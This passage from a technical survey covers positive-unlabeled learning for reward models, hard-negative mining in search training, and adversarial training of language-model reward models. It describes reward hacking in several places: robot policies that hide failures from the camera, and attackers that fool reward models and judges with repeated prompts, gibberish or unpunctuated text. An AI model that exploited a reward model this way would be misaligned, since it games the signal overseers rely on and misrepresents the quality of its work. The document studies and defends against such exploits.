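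The discriminators' scores on held-out data support Xu and Denil's explanation. During training on the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes, but it classified fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as successes. The PU discriminator classified all demonstrations in both groups as successes. Both discriminators rejected nearly all held-out failures.

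PURL also applies to reward models trained on numerical scores. Here, Xu and Denil gave a reward model recordings labeled with the true reward, from policies at every stage of training. A policy optimized against this model alone found states where the model was wrong:

- The walker held a walking pose without moving.
- The arm dropped the banana while its gripper was outside the camera's view.
- In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

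PURL adds a discriminator that estimates whether the reward model is reliable in a given state. The discriminator is trained with the reward model's training states as positive examples and the policy's states as unlabeled data. The policy receives the predicted reward if the discriminator's score exceeds 0.5, and zero otherwise.

On the lifting task, the reward model alone overestimated the reward. Adding an ordinary discriminator, which treats all the policy's states as unreliable, led to underestimates. Adding the PU discriminator gave the smallest errors, and the resulting policy performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models instead helped the walker at first, but its policy later deteriorated.

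A further test on lifting used cubes as the irrelevant objects in the demonstrations and taller blocks in the policy's environment. An ordinary discriminator can tell the two sources apart by the blocks alone. The PU versions did better for both imitation and scored recordings, possibly because the tall blocks appear in every policy output and so cannot help a classifier that has to count some of those outputs as good and others as bad.

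### Demonstrations are rarely a random sample

PU learning uses the labeled positives to represent the good outputs in the unlabeled pool, so the two must have the same distribution. The usual version of this assumption, which most PU methods depend on, is that every good example is equally likely to be labeled, whatever its features. Bekker and Davis call this "selected completely at random".

Demonstrations from one expert violate this assumption. Suppose the expert always grasps a mug from the left, while half of the policy's 40 successes grasp it from the right. The loss subtracts the penalty for 40 successes from the left, but the pool contains only 20. If the classifier scores those 20 highly and everything else near zero, the estimate falls below zero and the reverse step begins. This step raises scores in the pool until the equivalent of 20 more outputs count as good, and these may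 be failures rather than the successes from the right.

The bias can be less obvious than this. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labeled examples are often the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Experts, too, tend to demonstrate clean successes, while a policy's early successes may be clumsy. If engineers know how likely each kind of success was to be recorded, they can correct the bias by weighting the examples during training. But weighting can't make up for a kind of success that the expert never demonstrated.

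The assumption also requires every positive example to be good. When some demonstrations are poor, *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses the roles and treats the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture.

### A class prior that keeps changing

The class prior η should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil acknowledge this but keep it fixed at values found by search: 0.5 for lifting, 0.7 for stacking, and 0.25 or 0.5 for walking, depending on the type of reward. On lifting, values that were too low made the discriminator reject everything, including held-out demonstrations, while values that were too high made it accept everything, including held-out failures. By the end of training, the PU discriminator classified about half of the policy's states as successes. Xu and Denil take this as correct because it matches their prior of 0.5, but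 the loss pushes the share toward the chosen prior regardless of the true share.

A short calculation shows what a fixed prior does to the reward. Write p(x) for how common an output is among the positives and q(x) for how common it is in the pool. At each x, the PU loss weights −ln D(x) by ηp(x) and −ln(1 − D(x)) by q(x) − ηp(x). The best score is the first weight divided by the sum of both:

D(x) = ηp(x)/q(x) = η · r(x), up to a maximum of 1,

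where r is the density ratio. So with unlimited data, PU learning never reverses GAIL's ranking of two outputs. Its benefits have to come from less overfitting on limited data and from a different reward scale.

Suppose that successes and failures never look alike and that the policy's successes are distributed like the expert's. A success then has a density ratio of 1 divided by the policy's success rate, which gives these ideal scores for a success:

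| Policy's success rate | GAIL | PU, prior fixed at 0.5 | PU, correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the correct prior, a success would keep its full score throughout training. If the prior is fixed, the score starts to fall once the success rate exceeds the prior, and a perfect policy gets 0.5, as it does under GAIL.

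Early in training, the fixed prior η is too high. If η is 0.5 but only 10 of 100 outputs are successes, a classifier that scores the demonstrations at 0.9 can satisfy the loss only by also giving high scores to the equivalent of 40 failures. The replay pool prolongs this stage because it still contains failures from earlier policies.

A prior that is slightly too high may be safer than one that is too low. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with priors between 80% and 120% of the true value. Underestimates did more damage than overestimates, and on their photograph dataset the 120% setting worked best. They suggest that a higher prior triggers the correction more often and so protects against overfitting. However, they only tested errors of up to 20%, which are small compared with the change in an agent's success rate as it climbs from zero to nearly 100%.

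### Raising the prior for image generators

Xu and Denil suggested a schedule for η and asked whether PU learning would also help image generators. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried both in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*. Their discriminator treats generated images as a mixture of realistic and unrealistic ones, and they raised the prior smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7 during training. They added this to four kinds of GAN, tested each on five image collections, and improved the FID in 19 of the 20 cases. For a standard GAN, the FID fell from 43.4 to 31.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 46.1 to 16.9 on small pictures of cats.

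Much of the improvement on cats came from more stable training. When Guo and colleagues measured the FID every 10,000 steps, the standard GAN's scores ranged from 19 to 95 and the PU version's from 13 to 19. All of these experiments used a single random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The schedule was not clearly useful. Guo and colleagues compared it on the cat pictures with a faster schedule that started at 0.3, and with priors fixed at 0.3 and 0.5. The faster schedule had the worst average results. The fixed prior of 0.3 was more stable than either schedule and about as good. The fixed prior of 0.5 did worst at the beginning and best at the end, though with large fluctuations. A schedule set in advance can't follow the quality of a particular generator, even though a rising prior makes sense in theory.

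### Estimating the prior from data

The alternative is to estimate η during training. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, explain why the data alone cannot determine it. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are good. The same pool could also consist of 20 good outputs and 80 bad ones, 20 of which look exactly like good ones. Both descriptions predict the same data, so an estimator needs an assumption that rules out the second.

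Garg and colleagues assume that almost all examples a classifier scores above some threshold are positives. If 50% of held-out positives and 20% of the pool score above that threshold, the estimated prior is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Their method uses the data to choose a threshold high enough that the top group is mostly positives, but low enough that the group isn't too small to give a reliable estimate. During training, it leaves out the share η of unlabeled examples that look least like negatives and treats the rest as bad. Repeating the two steps improved both the estimate and the classifier on image and text datasets.

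This assumption is less likely to hold in a reward-model loop, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly. If failures that look like successes make up another 5% of the pool and also score above the threshold, the estimate rises to 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. The estimate falls when the pool contains kinds of success that are missing from the positives. If half of the good outputs are of a missing kind and score below the threshold, only 10% of the pool passes and the estimate drops to 0.10/0.50 = 0.2.

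### Stored data and a constant prior

The true prior stays constant if the unlabeled pool doesn't change. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), which trains a PU reward model on demonstrations and a large, fixed set of unlabeled robot recordings. ORIL then labels all the recordings with the learned rewards and trains a policy on them without running the robot. The reward model trains on only half of the unlabeled recordings, to discourage memorization.

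The robot experiments used 8,000 recordings for each of four tasks and used 161 to 298 successful ones as demonstrations. The table gives scores averaged over three runs for two of the tasks, in which an arm slides an object or stacks a banana. The PU and TRAIL versions also used augmentation and the data split.

| Reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| PU learning | 214 | 257 |
| TRAIL's constraint | 224 | 178 |
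| Augmentation and data split only | 173 | 232 |
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

PU learning improved on augmentation and splitting alone in both tasks, but TRAIL's constraint did slightly better on the first.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout without measuring it. They report that about 25% of the robot recordings were successful, but they also say each success had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration. Given the number of demonstrations, that would imply success rates between 32% and 60%.

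Another of their experiments incidentally tested how much the prior matters. They doubled the stored data for four simulated control tasks by adding poor recordings, which roughly halved the share of good ones, and left η at 0.5. The score rose by 10% on one task, hardly changed on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The poor recordings may have hurt the policy's training directly, though. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) found that its results were not sensitive to the prior. This tolerance may not extend to a policy that keeps producing new outputs because, unlike a stored dataset, such a policy can adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

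### Which outputs count as good

Even a correct prior determines only how many outputs the classifier should count as good. In the earlier example of 100 outputs with 40 successes, 40 of the 60 failures might be convincing fakes, in which the gripper only appears to hold the object. A classifier that gives 0.9 to the successes and nearly zero to everything else has a PU loss of about 0.04. The loss is the same if it instead gives 0.9 to the fakes and nearly zero to everything else, including the successes, or if it gives every output 0.60.

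The classifier would score the fakes low if it had unlimited data, because they never appear among the positives. When it has only a few dozen demonstrations, its scores depend on which outputs it treats as similar to those demonstrations. Xu and Denil acknowledge that this is left to the classifier's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others.

The reverse step can make a bad choice worse. With the logistic loss, it raises each output's log-odds in proportion to its current score, so a fake that scores 0.8 is pushed up eight times as much as a success that scores 0.1. GAIL would lower the score of a fake that had become common, because it treats all of the policy's outputs as bad. PU learning gives up some of this protection to avoid penalizing real successes.

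In the lifting experiment, the PU discriminator withheld reward when the gripper left the camera's view, so the choice was good enough there. A few known failures would make the choice less arbitrary. Xu and Denil derive a loss for this purpose that combines positives, negatives and unlabeled data, but they did not test it. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) assumes that a policy run that earns more reward than the expert may have passed through forbidden states, and uses PU learning to identify those states.

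### Users who say nothing

Language-model companies have a similar problem when they interpret user behaviour. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, but someone who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) trains reward models on such signals. The positives come from users rather than from a fixed set of expert examples, and the reward model is frozen before the policy trains.

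They argue that ordinary PU learning does not fit this case because the chance of a reaction varies. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Their method, ImplicitRM, therefore estimates two probabilities for every answer: y, that the user liked it, and t, that the user would react to an answer they liked. A copy occurs only if both are true, so its probability is y × t. An answer without a copy was liked with probability

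y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

For an answer with y = 0.8, the probability that a silent user liked it depends on t. It is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 in casual conversation, where t = 0.25, and 0.08/0.28 = 0.29 for a factual question, where t = 0.9. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as soft labels, updates both estimates, and repeats this on the next batch.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this on three datasets of rated answers. They hid the ratings and simulated which answers users would react to. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

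| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| PU learning without the correction | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| PU learning with the correction | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement on the first two datasets came from ordinary PU learning, while on PKU-SafeRLHF ImplicitRM added more. Treating silence as dislike does more harm when users react less often. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than that approach's when users reacted to 10% of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 higher when they reacted to 90%.

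The better reward models also produced safer policies. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with GRPO against each reward model and had another language model judge its answers. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the safety score was 0.84 with the reward model that treated missing feedback as dislike, 0.91 with the best competing method, and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

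Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but the feedback alone can't confirm that they are. It shows only how often users copy an answer, which depends on the product y × t. The copying rate is 20% whether 80% of users like an answer and a quarter of those copy it, or 40% like it and half of those copy it. As with the class prior, separating the two explanations requires something beyond the data, and ImplicitRM relies on how its networks generalize across answers. The simulated users followed the rule that the method assumes, so a test on real users' clicks and copies would be harder.

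## Hard negatives in search training, and how many are mislabeled

Engineers who train search engines also treat missing feedback as negative. People label one or a few relevant passages for each query, and engineers treat every other passage in the collection as irrelevant. MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing users' questions, has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 labeled relevant per question (Qu, Ding and colleagues, *RocketQA*, 2020).

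The model being trained is a retriever, which turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and scores each passage by the dot product of its list with the query's. Hard-negative mining runs each training query through a retriever and uses the top-ranked unlabeled passages as negatives. For the question "How many kilohertz in a megahertz," Qu and colleagues show a passage ranked 14th that is a good hard negative because it mentions megahertz only to describe processor speeds. The passage ranked 2nd is also unlabeled, so mining would use it as a negative too, but it answers the question by converting 0.005 megahertz to 5 kilohertz.

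### Why hard negatives dominate training

Retrievers usually train on a loss that compares one positive with many negatives:

loss = −ln( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₘ)) )

Here s⁺ is the positive's score and s₁ to sₘ are the scores of the negatives. The derivative with respect to a negative's score sⱼ is

e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₘ)),

so training pushes each negative down in proportion to its own share of the total. Suppose the positive scores 10, one hard negative scores 9, and 1,000 easy negatives score 0. The hard negative's share is 0.26, while the easy ones have 0.03 between them. One hard example therefore has about eight times as much influence as 1,000 easy ones.

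The pairwise loss behaves the same way. The size of its gradient with respect to the rejected output's score is 0.007 when the positive leads by 5 points, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.993 when the positive trails by 5. If the rejected output is actually better and the model already scores it well above the positive, the wrong label has nearly its largest possible effect.

Random negatives soon become too easy for the retriever to learn much from. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) therefore introduced ANCE, which periodically finds new negatives by searching the collection with a recent version of the retriever. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares results on MS MARCO using MRR@10, the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage,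 counting 0 if none is in the top ten. MRR@10 rose from 0.261 with random negatives to 0.299 with negatives from BM25, a keyword-matching formula, and 0.330 with ANCE. Mining harder negatives doesn't account for all of this gain, since Qu and colleagues reached 0.324 with random negatives alone.

### RocketQA's manual check

Qu and colleagues took 100 questions and read the top-ranked passages that had no label. About 70% were relevant or highly relevant. They then compared retrievers trained with different negatives:

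| Negatives | MRR@10 on MS MARCO |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.333 |
| Random plus top-ranked, unfiltered | 0.260 |
| Random plus top-ranked, filtered | 0.364 |

The filter is a cross-encoder, a slower model that processes the question and the passage together. It keeps a passage as a negative only if it scores the passage's relevance below 0.1. Qu and colleagues checked the labels it assigned with high confidence and found that more than 90% were correct. The cross-encoder's own training also used unlabeled passages as negatives, but these were a random sample of the top 1,000 results, where relevant passages are probably much rarer than at the very top.

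Unfiltered mining doesn't always hurt. ANCE used no filter and improved on earlier retrievers, and *SimANS* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2022) reports a large gain from top-ranked negatives on data from Bing. The outcome probably depends on how many of the chosen passages are relevant, which varies greatly between queries. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) describes one query with unusually complete labels, for which 45 of the retriever's top 50 passages were relevant.

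### How mining concentrates the errors

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 unlabeled passages and 200 of them, or 2%, are relevant. A fairly good retriever ranks 160 of the 200 in its top 500. If those 500 become the negatives, 32% of their labels are wrong. Among the other 9,500 passages, only 0.4% would be. The general rule is

error rate after mining = error rate in the pool × (share of good items captured) / (share of the pool mined),

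which here gives 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.05 = 0.32. A retriever that ranks at random would leave the rate at 2%. A perfect one would raise it to 40% in the top 500 and to 100% in the top 200. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, name this as a basic limit of mining, because the labels get worse as the retriever gets better.

The loss then amplifies the labeling errors because it gives more weight to negatives with higher scores. If the 160 relevant passages score 2 points higher than the other 340, each gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as each of the others. Together they receive 78% of the downward push, although they make up 32% of the negatives and 1.6% of the pool.

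### Skipping the hardest negatives

Very hard negatives can ruin training even when the labels are right. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. Their loss for a photograph, a second one of the same person (the positive) and one of somebody else (the negative) is

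max(0, distance to the positive − distance to the negative + 0.2),

where the distances are squared. They found that choosing the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, so that it gives every face the same position.

The formula shows how training can favor collapse. A collapsed network has distances of zero and a loss of 0.2. If the positive is at 0.5 and the hardest negative at 0.3, the loss is 0.4, so collapsing would halve it. Schroff and colleagues instead choose "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin of 0.2. A negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, which collapsing would double. They also search for negatives within batches of about 1,800 photographs rather than the whole dataset, partly because mislabeled and poor-quality faces would dominate the hardest examples.

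Search engineers use similar rules to avoid mislabeled passages. Zhou and colleagues measured the gradients from the top 200 negatives on MS MARCO and found much higher variance in the top ten than further down, which they attribute to relevant passages. They therefore choose each negative with a probability proportional to

exp(−a(s − s⁺ − b)²),

where s is its score and a and b are settings. This favors passages that score about as high as the positive and makes both higher and lower scores less likely. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) accepts only negatives that score below 95% of the positive's score. *ItColBERT* (2026), an Italian retriever, discarded the top five results for each query. Its mined negatives still brought a significant gain only on the benchmark they came from.

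### A statistical correction

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct the loss without identifying the mislabeled negatives. They trained image networks without labels, using a distorted copy of an image as its positive and random other images as negatives. With ten equally common classes, one negative in ten belongs to the same class as the original. If τ is that share, the average of e^s over the true negatives is

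(average over all images − τ × average over positives) / (1 − τ).

This is the subtraction from PU learning, applied to a different loss. It also needs a lower limit to prevent impossible values. If the averages are 2 for all images and 6 for positives, with τ = 0.1, the corrected average is (2 − 0.6)/0.9 = 1.56. The correction improved accuracy by 4.26% on the image collection STL-10. On a 100-class set, where τ is only about 1%, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%.

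The formula assumes random negatives. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) extended it to favor hard ones and warned that any mislabeled negatives the correction misses do more damage as hardness increases. A higher τ also makes the estimate less reliable. In Chuang and colleagues' error bound, the term that comes from having few positives is proportional to τ/(1 − τ), so it becomes 21 times as large when τ rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the rate found in RocketQA's check. The right τ also differs between queries, but the original method uses one value for everything, as *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out.

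### Relabeling with language models

Language models can now check the negatives one by one. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini screen the mined negatives in seven search datasets and had the stronger GPT-4o recheck the suspicious cases. They left one of the datasets unchanged because its task was unusual. Their counts imply that 67% of MS MARCO's training queries had at least one mislabeled negative, although they report 56% in the text. The share was about 33% for Natural Questions, 12% for FEVER and 3% for SciDocsRR.

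The rate per passage is much lower. Each MS MARCO query in this collection has 25 mined negatives, and across the datasets, 58% of the affected queries had only one mislabeled passage. That puts the rate for MS MARCO at roughly 4% to 7%, compared with 70% in RocketQA's check of top-ranked passages. Other estimates lie in between. For multilingual retrieval, *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports filtering out over 20% of candidates as mislabeled.

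Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, used the open model Qwen3-32B on the same seven datasets. For each passage, the model copies out a snippet that helps answer the query or reports that there is none. It then ranks the snippets:

- A negative whose snippet ranks above the labeled positive's becomes a positive.
- A negative with a lower-ranked snippet is too ambiguous to use, so they remove it.
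- A negative without a snippet stays.

On average, this procedure relabeled 1.6 of every ten negatives and removed 2.2. The table shows results for the same small retriever, E5-base, averaged over 16 test sets. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top.

| Treatment of the negatives | Labeling model | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0.508 |
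| 95% score limit | — | 0.511 |
| Remove every affected query | GPT-4o | 0.506 |
| Remove mislabeled passages | GPT-4o | 0.511 |
| Relabel them as positives | GPT-4o | 0.515 |
| Relabel some, remove ambiguous ones | Qwen3-32B | 0.521 |
| Relabel some, remove ambiguous ones | Qwen3-8B | 0.501 |

The gains are small, but larger on the seven test sets whose subjects did not appear in training, where the score rose from 0.425 to 0.445 with GPT-4o and to 0.446 with Qwen3-32B. The last row shows that a weak labeler can do harm. Qwen3-8B relabeled 3.1 of every ten negatives and removed 3.9, about twice as many as the larger model.

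Even the stronger labelers often disagree with people. GPT-4o's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 and Qwen3-32B's had 0.37, on different samples, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, the query was which of two named magazines is about food, and GPT-4o labeled passages about other food magazines as relevant.

### When an optimizer produces the candidates

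The selection effect should carry over to reward models, since the arithmetic is the same for any scored pool. If the reward model is better than chance, choosing the policy's highest-scoring outputs as negatives raises the share of good outputs among them. Training the policy can also raise the share of good outputs in the whole pool, because the policy learns to produce what scores highly. This doesn't happen in search, where the passages stay the same while the retriever improves, so the pool's error rate stays at 2%.

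The high scorers also include exploits, which are the most important negatives for training a reward model. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 policy outputs are good, 100 are exploits that score just as high, and 600 are mediocre. If the top 400 become negatives, 75% of those labels are wrong. A semi-hard rule or a score limit that skips these 400 removes the mislabeled outputs and every exploit. In search this does little harm because the collection has plenty of other hard negatives.

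Separating good outputs from exploits takes information other than the score, such as a second model's judgment. Suppose a judge accepts 270 of the 300 good outputs but also 50 of the 100 exploits. Removing everything it accepts leaves 30 good outputs and 50 exploits as negatives, so 38% of the remaining negatives are mislabeled. Relabeling everything it accepts would instead add 320 positives, including 50 exploits that training would then reward. Relabeling worked better than removal in search, but nobody had optimized those passages against the retriever. When a policy is optimized against the reward model, removal may be safer unless a person confirms the new positives, as in VICE-RAQ.

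Some reward-model researchers look for evidence that a negative is bad. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), the negatives are wrong answers sampled from the model. If the model keeps answering correctly, the method creates errors by changing an operator or a sign. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) uses a verifier to pick solutions that contain errors despite the model's confidence in them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* uses a later step from the same solution as the negative for an earlier point, because model-generated negatives would need filtering or human validation. The later step could still be mislabeled if it doesn't depend on the skipped steps.

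Fewer labels are wrong with a pairwise loss, because "rejected" means only that an output is worse than the one it is paired with. *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (2025) deliberately rejects correct answers that score lower than the best correct one. If the positives are excellent, most of a policy's good outputs are valid negatives, and only those that match or beat the positive are mislabeled.

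Models can also learn to recognize generated candidates as generated. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write hard negatives for search queries but took the positives from the ordinary collection. A retriever trained only on these negatives scored 0.0002 in nDCG@10 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.77 for one trained on mined passages. It had probably learned to detect generated text, which doesn't help it rank a collection that contains none.

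Mixing generated and mined negatives lowered the score to 0.74. During this training, a generated negative's weight fell from slightly more than a mined one's to less than 0.5% of it, because the retriever learned to recognize generated text by its style. Zhang and colleagues raised the score to 0.78 by having the language model change specific facts that made the positive relevant, and by adding a training term that keeps generated negatives from all scoring alike. In the reward-model loop, all the negatives come from the policy and none of the positives do, so the reward model may be able to separate them by style alone. Adding bad answers from the same source as the positives would make style a less reliable cue.

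## Adversarial training of language-model reward models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Adv-RM uses the second score to distinguish exploits from good answers, then retrains the target with the exploits as negatives. The language model that writes these answers is separate from the policy that will later learn from the reward model, so it can find weaknesses before that policy does.

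### How Adv-RM finds its negatives

Write R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T is the average R₁ of ordinary answers to the same prompt, which come from the language model that the attacker started as. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T

R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C is meant to make answers below the threshold earn less than those above it. The paper's appendix sets C to −25, but the formula needs +25. Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

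The large λ matters because two models can both rate an answer as good but give it different scores. Suppose the target gives one answer a 5 and the second model gives it a 1, while another answer gets a 1 and a −2. With λ = 1, the attacker's reward is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so it learns to write answers that both models rate as good. With λ = 10, the rewards are −5 and 21, so it learns to write answers that only the target rates as good.

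A filter then keeps an answer only if R₁ is above T and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Suppose λ = 10 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary answers. The standard deviation of R₁ − 10R₂ is then √(1 + 100 − 16) ≈ 9.2, so the difference must exceed 18. An answer with R₁ = 1 passes only if R₂ is below −1.7, which is roughly the lowest 4% of scores. In practice, "disagreement" means that the second model gives a very low score to an answer that the target scores above average.

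Each answer that passes is paired, as the rejected answer, with an ordinary preferred answer to the same prompt that has an above-average R₁. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack the new model. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, which they attribute to overfitting, because the attacks are not very diverse.

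Both examples in a pair come from models with the same starting point, so the reward model can't tell them apart just by recognizing generated text. The search retriever in Zhang and colleagues' experiment probably relied on that shortcut.

### Attacks on small and large reward models

In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. It labeled the training data for two smaller reward models, which differed only in the order of that data, and judged the attacks. An attack met the strict standard if the target reward model scored it above average and the judge scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM met this standard on all 128 test prompts. A policy trained on the target's score for three times the best number of steps met it on 1.3% of prompts, and TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, never met it. On the training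 prompts, Adv-RM's success rate was 93%, but it fell to 16% when both reward models had equal weight and to zero without the threshold T.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that had scored near the top of a public benchmark. For these models, an attack succeeded if the target preferred the attack's answer to another answer and the judge preferred the other answer. Four people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced which answer.

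| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Over-optimized policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each target had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. The two language-model judges disagreed widely about the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool such judges too.

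The attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one target to another. This is partly because Llama-Nemotron served as the second model in the attacks on the other two targets, so the attacker learned to avoid responses that Llama-Nemotron scored highly.

### Policies trained on the repaired reward model

The paper's introduction reports that policies can train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appears. The results section reports two to three times as many, counting the steps during which language-model judges rated the policy above its starting point. In the synthetic test, peak quality rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality held up after the peak, which matters most to engineers who can't tell when to stop training.

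Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Compute use tripled, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, because each round trains another attacker and another reward model. The human judges rated only the attacks, not the final policies.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several adversarial training methods and also found less reward hacking. Policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase the judge's preference further, and the resulting reward model had a higher loss on held-out data than one trained without adversarial training.

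### Inferring a bad answer from disagreement

Nobody reads the 1,000 rejected answers before they enter the training data. The human judgments of the attacks on large models give an indirect estimate of how many labels would be wrong. If the target preferred the attack in every pair that people judged, then they confirmed the label in all of the Skywork pairs, but failed to confirm it in 17% of the Llama-Nemotron pairs and 21% of the Nemotron 340B pairs. Some of the unconfirmed pairs may be ties rather than wrong labels. The labels look much more accurate than those of the top-ranked search passages in RocketQA's check.

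In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues also compared disagreement with true quality, as measured by the judge. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacker's. Squaring these correlations shows that disagreement accounts for 0.25% of the variation in quality among ordinary answers and 49% among attacks. Disagreement is therefore nearly useless as a guide to quality unless it is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing a policy for ordinary levels of disagreement would mostly add noise.

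A correlation of −0.70 still doesn't show that the filter is accurate near its cutoff. Correlations tend to be stronger when the data cover a wider range, and the attacker's outputs probably run from mildly odd to nonsensical.

Subtle exploits are likely to escape the filter. An answer that states a small mistake confidently may cause no more disagreement than a good one, so it would never become a negative. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and a version altered to exploit the reward model. On average, each model scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. But when the alteration was to remove hedges, one model did so in only 21% of pairs and another in 40%. If these two served as Adv-RM's target and second model, they would often both score the altered answer higher.

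Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses flaws that all its reward models share. Its attack reward trains the attacker to avoid exploiting them. If both models give a bad answer a score of 2, the attacker earns 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, far less than the 21 it earns when the second model gives the answer a low score. Two models trained on the same preferences are especially likely to share flaws. If the labelers favored long answers, both models will learn to score long answers higher.

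The two models can also disagree because the second one is wrong. A good but unusual answer that scores 1.5 with the target and −2 with the second model would pass the filter and be mislabeled as a negative. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research had encountered this problem in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They were training a classifier to detect injuries in stories, and they rewarded an attacker for writing text on which two versions of the classifier disagreed. Often, the versions disagreed because one had raised a false alarm about harmless text. Adv-RM's heavier weight on the second model doesn't rule out such cases, but very bad text is probably much easier to find than good text that a competent reward model scores very low.

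### What a failed attack proves

When Adv-RM's attack fails after two rounds, this kind of attacker can no longer find answers on which the target and the second model disagree strongly. The target may have become more accurate, but it may also have learned to agree with the second model, even where that model is wrong.

In the synthetic test, StyleAdv, which rewrites answers in styles such as Shakespearean English, succeeded on none of the 128 prompts. Adv-RM succeeded on all of them against the same reward model, so testing with StyleAdv alone would have made the model look safe.

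An attacker's success also depends on how long it trains. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attacker whose outputs pass through a fixed scrambling of tokens, the word fragments language models write in. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored it above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Before training, 1.1% of attacks succeeded and the average score was −18. By the end, all succeeded and the average score was 44, compared with 17 for GPT-5's answers.

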